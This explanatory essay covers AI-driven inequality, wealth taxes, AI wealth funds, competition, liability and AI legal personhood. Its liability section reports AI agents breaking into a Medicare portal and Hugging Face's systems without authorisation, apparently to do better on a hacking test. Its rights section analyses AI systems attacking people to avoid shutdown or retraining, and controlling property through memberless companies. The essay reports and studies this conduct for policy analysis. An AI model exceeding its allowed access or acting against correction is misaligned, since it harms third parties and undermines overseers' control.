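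The argument starts from how unequally people own things today. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from wealth, income inequality would rise to about 0.75, above the highest national figure on record, 0.63 in South Africa in 2014. Even 0.75 may be too low, because much of what poorer Americans own is housing, which would gain little from automation. For shares in public companies, the coefficient is above 0.9.

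Differences in saving would then widen the gap. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes that earn 20 per cent a year. One reinvests 90 per cent of its return, and the other reinvests half. After 30 years the thriftier family is about eight times as rich. A family that has spent its fortune can rebuild it from wages when people earn them, but it could not in a fully automated economy.

Newcomers overtake old fortunes mainly by founding companies, and superhuman AI could also close that route. If AI systems found and run the new companies, the gains go to whoever owns those systems. Small investors may be unable to buy a stake, because more capital is now in private firms. Trammell and Patel report that these firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. Poor countries would have a similar problem, because they have caught up partly by putting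 cheap labour to better use.

### A global tax on wealth

Trammell and Patel conclude that a highly progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. A flat consumption tax could raise revenue but would still let ownership concentrate completely. They want the capital tax to be global because investors can easily move. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and puts all new investment in one after the other raises its tax. At a return of 5 per cent, the investor would have twice as much in the low-tax country as in the other after around a decade. At 100 per cent, this would take less than a year. A tax haven that attracted enough robot factories might outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

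The economist Brian Albrecht disputes both the forecast and the remedy in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026). He points out that rapid progress makes equipment obsolete quickly. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value each year and savers want a 3 per cent return on top of that, capital has to earn at least 33 per cent a year, however much of it there already is, or accumulation will stop. Labour's share of income could then fall a long way without reaching zero.

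He also argues that workers would end up paying a tax on capital. Suppose savers insist on earning 4 per cent after tax. With a 20 per cent tax, a machine has to earn 5 per cent before tax, so firms stop buying machines that would earn 4.5 per cent. Workers then have less equipment, produce less and earn less. A global tax wouldn't solve this, because savers could spend their money instead of saving it.

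Albrecht's objection is strong while wages still matter, but it would be weak in an economy where hardly anyone earns them. Trammell and Patel accept that their tax would slow growth, but think it would still be worthwhile. Albrecht also simplifies by measuring inequality as the division of income between workers and owners, so his model is of little use for studying concentration among the owners.

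Recent attempts show how hard it is to tax wealth even in one place. In autumn 2025, France debated a yearly minimum tax of 2 per cent on fortunes of at least €100 million (Prospect, *Gabriel Zucman*, 2026). Such a tax would hardly slow a fortune growing at 18 per cent a year, like the thriftier family's. In November 2026, 52 per cent of Californian voters rejected Proposition 40, a one-time 5 per cent tax on people worth more than $1 billion. Voters also approved Proposition 42, which bans the state from taxing financial assets in future, according to WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*. Opponents of the tax outspent its supporters ten to one.

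Supporters had expected the 5 per cent tax on billionaires' wealth to raise $100 billion, but a Stanford study put the figure at about $30 billion, CBS News reports. The study found that billionaires who had already left took $540 billion with them, or 30 per cent of the total. That implies a total of $1.8 trillion, so their departure alone would cut revenue from $90 billion to $63 billion. The study's estimate must also allow for large further losses.

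Voters were more willing to support taxes on high incomes. In the same elections, voters in Washington State upheld a 9.9 per cent tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado voters adopted a rate of 8.4 per cent on income above that level.

### Cash payments and public funds

Governments could send people money, but the cost would be large compared with ordinary tax revenue. Paying everyone a fifth of average income would cost 20 per cent of national income, which is more than the government collects in total in the example with labour's share at 30 per cent. If average income doubled and the payment stayed the same, it would cost 10 per cent. Generous payments therefore depend on AI producing a lot of growth, and people may lose their jobs before that growth happens.

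A public wealth fund would own shares in AI companies and pay people from the returns. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders published a bill for a 50 per cent tax, paid in shares, on AI companies with gross receipts of at least $200 million. The government would distribute 5 per cent of the resulting fund's value every year. Sanders values the fund at $7 trillion, so it would pay out $350 billion a year, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million Americans. The headline of Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) is therefore misleading, since paying $1,000 a month would take a fund of more than $80 trillion.

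A tax paid in new shares takes no cash from a company. If a company with 100 shares issues another 100 to the fund, its existing owners are left with half of the company. Korinek and Lockwood see public shareholdings as a form of insurance, because they pay little if AI disappoints and a lot if it takes over most work. But seizing shares once may lead investors to expect it again. Sanders's bill would also keep the government's stake at half. If a company sold new shares to pay for a data centre, it would have to give the fund an equal number, so outside investors would provide all the money but get only half the new shares. A fund that bought shares at market prices would avoid this problem, but would need money to start with.

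Supporters of an AI wealth fund cite the oil-funded ones in Alaska and Norway. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* (2026) notes that Alaska's payments fluctuate as the state takes money for its own budget, and that Norwegian politicians argue about which companies are ethical enough to own. An AI company can also make its next investments elsewhere, whereas oil deposits can't be moved.

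AI companies have endorsed milder versions. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund, higher taxes on top earners' capital gains and "taxes related to automated labor", according to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*. OpenAI warned that the gains might concentrate in "a small number of firms like OpenAI" but didn't say who would pay for the fund. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reports that the company later offered the US government between 1 and 5 per cent of its shares. A 5 per cent stake in a company worth $1 trillion would give each American about $7 a year if 5 per cent of the stake were distributed annually.

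In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman suggests that AI companies may want such a fund as insurance against regulation. This suspicion is reasonable, because a government that pays its citizens from AI profits loses money whenever its rules reduce those profits. In February 2025, President Trump ordered officials to plan a national wealth fund, but they had released no details by June 2026.

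Companies could also promise in advance to share extreme profits, an arrangement known as a windfall clause. A company might pledge half of any yearly profit above $1 trillion. If it made $3 trillion, it would owe $1 trillion, or about $125 for each person in the world. The pledge costs almost nothing today, so companies may sign it readily, but they can abandon it before they owe anything. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025, and the nonprofit received an ordinary shareholding instead.

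### Competition when the advantage is speed

In the United States and the European Union, a company may lawfully dominate a market by making a better product. Competition law prohibits agreements between rivals, harmful mergers and the abuse of a dominant position. A company that comes to dominate a market because its AI does research faster than anyone else's may therefore have done nothing illegal.

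Enforcement is also slow. The US government sued Google over its search business in October 2020, and the judge ruled on remedies in September 2025. A company that made two years of progress every year would make almost ten years of progress during a case of that length. Authorities could act sooner by blocking a company from buying rivals or signing exclusive deals for chips. They could also make a dominant company sell access to its models on equal terms, but this wouldn't help if the company kept its best model for its own research. That model would have no customers, so there would be no obvious market in which to measure dominance.

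Breaking up an AI company would be easier than breaking up a railway in one respect, since both halves could keep a copy of the best model. But each would have only part of the computing power, and two organisations instead of one would have to protect a dangerous system from theft. The two halves might also race each other and neglect safety. Sanders's bill would make companies separate their AI business from their other businesses, which would not reduce one AI developer's lead over another. Competition law could also hinder safety efforts, because rivals who agree to slow their research are restricting competition and might need an exemption.

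If authorities can't remove a company's lead, governments can tax the profit from it. Korinek and Lockwood distinguish the return investors need to fund a project from anything above it, which economists call rent. If investors need a 10 per cent return and earn 40 per cent, a tax that takes half of the extra 30 points leaves them with 25 per cent, so they would still have invested.

Rent is hard to distinguish from a reward for risk. Suppose four start-ups cost £100 million each, three fail completely and one returns £440 million. The four together return only 10 per cent, even though the successful one appears to have made a large excess profit. Taxing that profit heavily without compensating investors for the three failures would make the group a bad investment.

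### Boards and markets when AI makes the decisions

Company law is written for companies run by people. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, allows only human directors, and a British company must have at least one. Directors have to use their own judgement, but if an AI system understands the business far better than they do, they will be approving advice they can't check, like the directors of the supermarket chain in the earlier example. Human approval could then become the formality that Narayanan and Kapoor warned of, without any change in the law.

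Boards could still set limits in advance, for example by banning the system from buying other companies. The government directors Sanders proposes would face the same difficulty as other directors, because their votes would be of little use if they couldn't judge the proposals.

Markets could also become less competitive without anyone breaking the law. Suppose one of two petrol stations on the same road cuts its price by 2p. If the other takes a day to respond, the first gains a day's extra customers. If AI sets both prices and responds within a second, the first gains nothing, so neither station has a reason to cut. Prices stay high even though the owners have never spoken. Price-fixing laws generally require some kind of agreement, which would be hard to prove if the two AI systems had independently adopted the same strategy. The risk would be greater if both stations used the same model.

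### Adapting step by step

Those who expect slow change think governments can deal with these problems as they appear. The Tax Foundation, an American research group, says several of the new proposals would tax automation in general, not just AI. Its vice president for global tax policy, Sean Bray, told Bloomberg Government that AI was so far making employees more productive rather than replacing them. Albrecht says that as long as labour keeps a substantial share of income, governments can still tax wages, subsidise low pay and invest in education.

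Governments already have much of what they would need to tax consumption and AI systems. Korinek and Lockwood point out that many countries have large value-added taxes, and that tax relief on retirement savings makes an income tax work partly like a consumption tax. Corporate taxes already apply to legal entities that aren't human, so they could become the basis for taxing AI systems.

Whether gradual change is enough depends on how fast labour's share falls. If it fell from 60 to 30 per cent over 30 years, the government in the example would lose 0.15 per cent of national income each year, which it could offset by raising its tax on capital by about 0.2 percentage points a year. If the same fall took three years, the government would lose 1.5 per cent of national income each year and have to raise the rate by about 2 points annually, while millions of people needed help at once. Few legislatures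 could agree on that in time. Legislatures could prepare by passing a law now that automatically raises the tax on capital if labour's share falls. California has moved in the opposite direction, since only another public vote can undo Proposition 42.

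## Liability and legal status

An AI agent has no money and can't be a defendant, so when one causes harm, a court has to find a person or company to hold responsible. The usual tests of fault assume a human mind. Prosecutors generally have to prove what someone knew or intended. In a negligence case, the court asks what a reasonable person would have foreseen and what precautions they would have taken. Two incidents in 2026 show how poorly these tests fit an agent that chooses its own methods.

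In June, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without permission, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The agent accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it accessed patient records. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to do better on the test. OpenAI had not told the agents to enter either system.

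### Whose intention counts

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on Hugging Face would make them read like an indictment with a confession included (Johnson, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, 2026). But courts can't make that substitution. In August, a federal appeals court ruled on Amazon's attempt to keep a shopping agent made by the AI company Perplexity off its website. The judges held that only a person can "access" a computer under the Act, so the shopper had accessed Amazon's computers and the agent was only a tool (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026).

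That reasoning works when a shopper sends an agent to a particular shop. No user sent the agents to Hugging Face, so it is unclear which person accessed it, as Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) points out. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the judges left open whether a developer could control an agent closely enough to count as the one who accessed a computer. The judges also did not decide whether developers have to pay compensation for what their agents do.

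Another law firm, Ballard Spahr (2026), thinks prosecutors could use the part of the Act on reckless damage, because OpenAI had weakened its models' safeguards for the test. This looks doubtful, because that part applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage as a result, so prosecutors would still need a person who meant to get in. Robert Morris, a student who released an early internet worm in 1988, was found guilty without having meant to cause damage, but he had meant his program to enter other people's computers.

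Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, argues that only the first company to have such an incident could claim that it didn't know what its agents might do. Repeated incidents do make it harder for a company to plead ignorance, but knowing that something may go wrong is different from intending it. A hospital, for example, knows that some of its operations will fail but doesn't intend the failures.

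Australian prosecutors would also have to prove that a person or company had the intent, because an AI agent can't legally hold one, the lawyer Blaine Hattie explains in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*. The Australian Federal Police said in November that nobody had formally reported a crime and that they had not opened a criminal investigation. A government review has suggested a new "failure to prevent" offence, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. A company would commit the offence if its model did harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone intended the harm, but courts would have to decide which steps were reasonable. Britain has had a similar offence for bribery since 2011.

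### What reasonable care means

Negligence doesn't require intent. A well-known American test, from a 1947 judgment by Learned Hand, is that someone is careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the chance of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose better isolation for a test costs £200,000 and would prevent an escape that does £5 million of damage. If the chance of an escape is 1 in 100, the expected loss is £50,000, and a company may reasonably do without the extra isolation. If earlier escapes show that the chance is closer to 1 in 10, the expected loss is £500,000, and doing without it is careless. Kajunju's point about repeated incidents is therefore much stronger in a negligence case than in a prosecution for hacking.

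Someone still has to estimate P, and the developer holds most of the evidence. In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil says Hugging Face's best argument would be that OpenAI acted unreasonably when it relaxed the safeguards. He doubts it would succeed, because testing a less restricted model has real benefits and OpenAI had taken other precautions. The computer scientist Toby Walsh told Information Age that OpenAI could simply have disconnected the computer from the internet. Disconnecting it suits the hacking test better than the Medicare task, because an agent needs a connection to look up public spending figures on the web.

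Foreseeability also differs between the two cases. Courts usually ask only whether a defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. Otherwise, the developer of an AI that is better than people at finding unexpected methods could nearly always argue that nobody had foreseen the method it used. A company that tests models for hacking ability can foresee hacking, but it is less obvious that OpenAI should have foreseen it in June from an agent that was looking up statistics.

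The delay in telling Australia is easier to judge, because people were responsible for it. OpenAI discovered the Medicare incident around 11 August and emailed the agency that runs the portal on 10 September. The agency took another five days to tell the country's cybersecurity authority, because the email went to an inbox that hardly anyone monitored. But to win damages for the delay, Australia would have to show that the extra month caused a loss.

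### Employers and keepers of wild animals

An employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it hired, trained and supervised them with perfect care. If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to do well on an internal exercise, OpenAI would have had to pay. This rule doesn't apply to an AI agent, because it is not an employee and has no legal duties to breach.

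Legislators could change that by giving AI systems duties. Weil compares the result with the rule for a nightclub, which is liable if its bouncer breaks a customer's arm at the door but not if he leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. The agents at Hugging Face were pursuing a goal that OpenAI had given them, so OpenAI would probably be liable. But if an agent acted on a goal it had picked up in training, the company would probably not be liable. That would be odd, because many safety researchers most fear AI that develops goals nobody intended.

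Weil therefore prefers strict liability, under which the defendant pays however careful it was. American courts already apply it to blasting with explosives and keeping wild animals, because these remain dangerous even when people take reasonable care. He argues that courts should also apply it to developing the most advanced AI. The intrusion happened even though OpenAI had rules against such behaviour, trained its models to follow them and used an isolated test environment. Bills in Rhode Island and New York would make the developer liable when an AI system does something for which a person could be sued, unless a user or an intermediary intended it or was negligent.

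Under strict liability, courts do not have to decide what counts as careful AI development. The company, which knows most about its own systems, also has a reason to find the cheapest way to reduce the risk. Companies might run fewer tests if they had to pay for every accident during testing. But a company that skipped tests would also be liable for any harm its untested model caused after release, so the rule would discourage testing mainly where companies expected never to be caught or never to be able to pay.

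### Putting a price on disasters

Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. If a company worth £100 billion risks causing £10 trillion of damage, it has no more to lose than if it risked £100 billion. Weil would require developers to carry insurance, starting before they release a model. Insurers can't cover the largest disasters either. When a small accident shows that a company has been risking a disaster too large to insure, he also wants courts to award punitive damages on top of compensation for the victim's loss.

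Suppose each test of a certain kind has a 1 in 100 chance of doing £1 million of damage and a one in a million chance of doing £1 trillion. The company and its insurers can pay at most £10 billion. The part of the disaster that nobody could pay for is £990 billion, so each test carries an expected uninsurable loss of £990,000. Since a small accident happens in one test out of 100, the court would add

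£990,000 / 0.01 = £99 million

to the £1 million that the victim of each small accident receives. On average, the company then pays for all the risk it creates, although the disaster may never happen.

No court could verify the figure of one in a million, on which the award depends. If the true chance were one in ten million, the right addition would be £9.9 million. The US Supreme Court also said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be constitutional, and the award in the example is 99 times the compensation. Legislators might avoid this limit by charging companies a fee for the risk in advance, but they would need the same estimate. Still, a rough figure may be better than the present arrangement, which in effect charges companies nothing for the uninsurable part of the risk.

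### Defective products

Manufacturers are often liable for defective products even if they weren't careless. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software, including AI. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity makes either point excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely. A manufacturer can also be liable for defects that appear later, through updates or because the product kept learning.

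The directive would help someone whose AI agent deleted their family photographs, because it covers the loss of private data as well as injury and damage to private property. It wouldn't help Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim, data used for professional purposes doesn't count, and a model in an internal test isn't on the market. The directive also allows a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict it. Developers of AI that people can't fully understand would have reason to rely on that defence.

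American states are trying similar claims over released products. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman for negligence and strict liability, among other claims, over ChatGPT's effects on its users, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI over the intrusions on 16 November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state avoids the question of what the agents intended by suing over what the company did and said. It claims that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law by misleading people about its safety practices,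 and that the company's testing is a public nuisance.

OpenAI told California that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named defendants would pay a total of $400,000, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be much larger if the court counted a violation for every customer who saw a misleading statement. The state also wants orders that would change how OpenAI works and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and these could matter far more than the penalties.

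The nuisance claim may be the harder one to win. A public nuisance has to affect a community or a considerable number of people, and the damage known so far fell on a small number of organisations. California argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the value of unsafe tests, so a judge would have to weigh harm that has mostly not happened yet. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

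### Whether an AI system could be a legal person

All these rules depend on identifying a human or a company behind the agent. A different approach would give the agent its own legal status. Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights and duties in law, and it doesn't require a human body or a mind, since companies have it.

In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), the American legal scholar Lawrence Solum first asked whether an AI system could serve as a trustee, managing money on behalf of someone else. One objection is that the system couldn't compensate anybody if it managed the money badly, but insurance could cover that. Another is that it couldn't cope with unforeseen circumstances, but whether it could depends on how capable it is. Solum then asked whether an AI system could claim constitutional rights for its own sake. Here the objections concern whether it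 has consciousness, feelings or interests, and he thought people would have little basis for an answer until they had lived with such systems.

Solum's two questions need separate answers. A legislature could let AI systems manage trusts for convenience, without believing that they have feelings. It could also decide that an AI system has feelings and protect it from cruelty, as many countries protect animals, without letting it own anything.

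### No personhood

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017) that making AI systems legal persons would help people avoid responsibility. If a company turned its riskiest agent into a separate legal person with £10,000 in the bank, and the agent did £1 million of damage, its victims would get 1 per cent of their losses. Companies can already do something similar with subsidiaries, but courts sometimes make the parent pay. A legislature that created AI persons would have to write new rules to prevent the same abuse.

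Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022 and Utah in 2024, in laws that also deny personhood to animals and bodies of water, among other things. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by banning AI systems from owning property or serving as company officers. These laws prevent anyone from shifting liability from an AI system's maker to the system itself, but they don't settle which person or company should pay.

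Laws that deny AI systems legal personhood may be easy to get round. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that existing company law already offers software something close to personhood. Someone sets up a limited liability company, an American form of company that needs no board of directors, and writes an operating agreement that requires it to do whatever a certain program decides. The founder then leaves, and the company carries on with no human members. The company can own property, sign contracts and sue, so the program that controls it can in effect do the same.

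Many states dissolve such a company if it has had no members for 90 days, and a court might refuse to recognise an arrangement so far from what legislators had in mind. Bayern has suggested that two companies could own each other, so that each has a member. The bans in Idaho and Utah don't clearly prevent any of this, because the company, not the AI system, is the legal person. An AI system could also avoid the need for a company without members by paying a person to remain a member and follow its instructions.

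### Duties without rights

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers should design agents that refuse to break important laws even when their users tell them to, and that legislators should place legal duties on the agents without granting them rights. They are concerned about AI "henchmen" that obey every instruction. A manager who wants to destroy evidence needs staff who will help, and some of them will refuse because they fear prison or think it wrong. An AI henchman removes that obstacle.

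Giving AI agents legal duties would also fill a gap in the rules on liability. If an agent had a duty not to enter other people's computers, a court could find that it had breached the duty and make its developer pay, as employers do for their employees' wrongs. The court could judge the breach by what the agent did and what information it had used, without deciding whether it had a mind.

Getting agents to obey the law is harder. OpenAI's rules for its models already prohibited what the models did at Hugging Face. Many laws are also vague, and an agent that refused whenever it saw a possible breach would be little use to a tax adviser or a newspaper. If it refused only in clear cases, a dishonest user could hide an illegal purpose by splitting the work into harmless-looking tasks.

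### Contracts between people and AI

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) defend limited rights for AI systems as a way to protect people, whether or not AI can suffer. They expect AI systems as capable as people to pursue goals that people don't share. Under present law, such a system is property, and its owner can switch it off or retrain it at any time. The system therefore has a reason to act against people before that happens, and people who realise this have a reason to act against the system first.

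Salib and Goldstein analyse this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. Some invented payoffs show the structure. The first number in each pair is what people get, and the second is what the AI system gets:

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **People keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
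| **People attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI system keeps the peace, people get a payoff of 4 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If it attacks, they get 1 by attacking too and 0 by not attacking. People therefore get more by attacking in both cases. The same is true for the AI system, so both sides attack and each gets 1.

Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for compensation. An earlier version of *AI Rights for Human Safety* says that a right not to suffer needless harm would have little effect. Trade gives humans and AI systems something to lose by destroying each other. If future trade is worth 2 to each side, the payoff from mutual peace is 5, while the payoff from attacking a peaceful partner is still 4.

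Contracts with AI systems have to be enforceable. Suppose an AI system agrees to design a drug in return for a year of computing time. Once it has handed over the design, the customer could save money by withholding the computing time. An AI system that expects this won't do the work. If it can sue and keep what it wins, both sides can rely on the deal.

Even with trade, peace isn't guaranteed. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because it gets 1 instead of 0. Let q be the probability people assign to the AI system keeping the peace. They get 5q on average from keeping the peace and 4q + (1 − q) from attacking, so keeping the peace is better only if q is above one half. If trade were worth 5, q would only need to be above one in five. Rights can therefore make cooperation rational, but each side also needs some reason to trust the other.

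The value of trade also depends on how long it lasts. If a year's trade is worth 0.1 and the AI system values next year about 5 per cent less than this one, trade that continues forever is worth about 2. If the system expects its developer to replace it in a year, trade is worth only 0.1. Peace is then worth 3.1 to the system, less than the 4 it would get from attacking. A right to own property would be worth little to a system without some protection against replacement, or at least a way to pass its earnings on to something it cares about.

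### When one side is far stronger

The payoff of 4 for a surprise attack could come from a 70 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 10, minus 3 for losses in the fight. Now suppose the AI system is far stronger, so it has a 99 per cent chance of winning and loses only 0.1 in the fight. Attacking is then worth 9.8. Peace without trade is worth 3 to it, so trade would have to add more than 6.8 to prevent an attack.

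Trade would probably become worth less at the same time. In the earlier example of contracts and invoices, an hour of a person's work saved the AI system three minutes. As the system's time became cheaper, those three minutes would be worth less to it. The courts would also lose power over it, because a judgment has force only if officials can carry it out. The United States signed hundreds of treaties with Native American nations, traded with them and had working courts, but broke many of the treaties once it was much stronger.

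The argument from self-interest fails when one side is much stronger than the other. Self-interest could still help if many AI systems of similar strength owned property and relied on the same courts, since taking others' property might put their own at risk. But they could also agree on rules that protected only one another. Property rights for AI systems might also speed up the shift in power, because the systems could spend their earnings on more computing power.

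The proposal is most useful while neither people nor AI systems can be confident of winning a conflict. People might then have to grant the rights before they seemed necessary, while they could still refuse. Peace would last beyond that period only if the AI systems had come to value it for some other reason, which again depends on how developers train them.

### Separate bundles of rights and duties

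In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Joel Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can put together differently for different purposes, rather than as all or nothing. One of their examples, a "Chartered Autonomous Entity", would have the rights to continue existing, own property and make contracts. In return, it would have to keep to its stated purpose, be transparent, avoid harming the wider system and maintain itself. A more flexible version could change its purpose, and a temporary one would exist for a limited time.

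The law already allows lawsuits against things without assuming that they have minds. Under maritime law, someone with a claim for damage can sue the ship itself, and a court can hold the ship in port until somebody pays, even if the owner is abroad or unknown. A court could similarly freeze the account and computing power of an AI agent whose developer had disappeared.

An AI agent is much harder to detain than a ship. If a chartered agent owes £1 million, it might copy itself to another country and leave the original with an empty account. The court would have to decide whether the copy was the same debtor, a new legal person or stolen property. Legislators could require each agent to register, keep a minimum sum on deposit and get permission before copying itself. An agent would have a reason to comply as long as it expected to earn more with its charter than without it.

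## Courts, regulators and legislatures

A court that froze an AI agent's account would have to explain why, and the agent's developer could appeal by showing that the explanation was wrong. Elections and newspaper criticism also work partly because people can follow the reasons officials give. If officials rely on AI systems whose reasoning they can't follow, these checks could weaken even if the decisions improve.

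### Why public decisions come with reasons

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller described what makes rules count as law through the story of Rex, a king who keeps failing at lawmaking. Rex decides every dispute himself, but his subjects can't find a pattern in his decisions. He writes a code and keeps it secret, then publishes one so obscure that even lawyers can't understand it. Fuller drew eight requirements from such failures. Rules have to be general, public, clear, consistent with each other, possible to obey and fairly stable. They should apply to future conduct, and officials have to follow them in practice.

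An AI system that decided welfare claims could fail several of these requirements even if it were fairer on average than the staff it replaced. If its developer updated it every month, the rule in force might change every month. If nobody could follow its reasoning, it would be hard to tell whether it was applying the published rules.

In 1981 the US government's road safety agency cancelled a rule that new cars must have airbags or automatic seat belts. It argued that manufacturers would mostly fit belts that people could detach, so the rule might save few lives. The Supreme Court overturned the decision in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), partly because the agency hadn't explained why it didn't simply require airbags. The judges could see this gap in the argument without knowing which policy would save more lives. They also refused to consider reasons that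 lawyers had thought of afterwards.

An AI system could write a persuasive explanation with no such gap for almost any decision. But the research on models' written reasoning showed that the explanation might have played no part in the decision, in which case judges reviewing it would not be checking how the decision was actually made.

### How the law treats opaque systems

In 2013 a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after he pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting. The judge referred to COMPAS, a commercial program that had rated Loomis a high risk for reoffending. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score because the program's maker kept secret how it weighted its inputs.

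Wisconsin's supreme court upheld Loomis's sentence in *State v. Loomis* (2016), although the trial judge had considered a risk score from a program called COMPAS. The court reasoned that Loomis could check the facts that went into the score and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But it said that a score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it required written warnings about COMPAS's secrecy and possible unfairness to minorities. These warnings are of limited use because they give judges no guidance on how much to discount a score. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem in the case.

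The Court of Justice of the European Union gave people stronger rights in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her credit too weak. The firm that assessed her credit said its method was a protected trade secret. It told her little more than that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and the information it gave her suggested that her credit was good.

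The judges held that the customer had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step wouldn't satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of a system doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

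The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how different data would have changed the result. This could work even for a system that nobody understands. If a lender says that another €200 of monthly income would have led to approval, an inspector can check by changing the income figure and running the system again. But the test doesn't show whether income was a good reason to refuse the customer, and inspectors can try only some of the possibilities, because even twenty yes-or-no facts can combine in more than a million ways.

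The right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a company might try to avoid it by having an employee approve each result. The same court had partly closed this gap in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, which held that a credit score counts as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" uses, which include hiring, welfare, policing and some work in courts. Under Article 14, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 86 gives people affected by many decisions based on these systems a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical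 devices. Article 86 depends on the same high-risk classification, so it will probably have little effect before those rules apply.

### Overseers who know less than the system

Suppose an AI system makes the right choice between two options 95 per cent of the time, its human overseer does so 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 23 per cent of cases, with the system right in 19 per cent of all cases and the overseer right in 4 per cent. An overseer who overruled the system whenever they disagreed would therefore be wrong about five times in six. A sensible overseer would soon stop overruling it, and human oversight would become a formality even if the overseer were diligent.

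An overseer can still be useful without judging the system's reasoning. She can notice that a file belongs to a different claimant, that the system used information the law forbids, or that it refused four times as many people this month as last. She can also suspend the system while someone investigates. These checks would catch many failures, but not a subtle mistake in an argument she can't follow. Article 14 seems to require more than these checks, because it calls for the overseer to interpret the output correctly.

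The rule in *Loomis* that a risk score may not determine a sentence would be harder to defend if AI surpassed human intelligence. A judge must have other reasons for the sentence, and those may be less accurate than the score. Many people would accept some loss of accuracy in sentencing in exchange for a decision that the prisoner can understand and dispute, but they might not accept it in a system that dispatches ambulances.

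### The hope that law could become certain

Better prediction might also make law easier to follow. In *The Path of the Law: Towards Legal Singularity* (2016), the Canadian law professor Benjamin Alarie expects more data and better methods of inference to remove nearly all uncertainty about what the law requires. People would still dispute facts, but the legal consequences of agreed facts would be clear. Alarie co-founded Blue J, a company whose software predicts how courts would decide tax questions.

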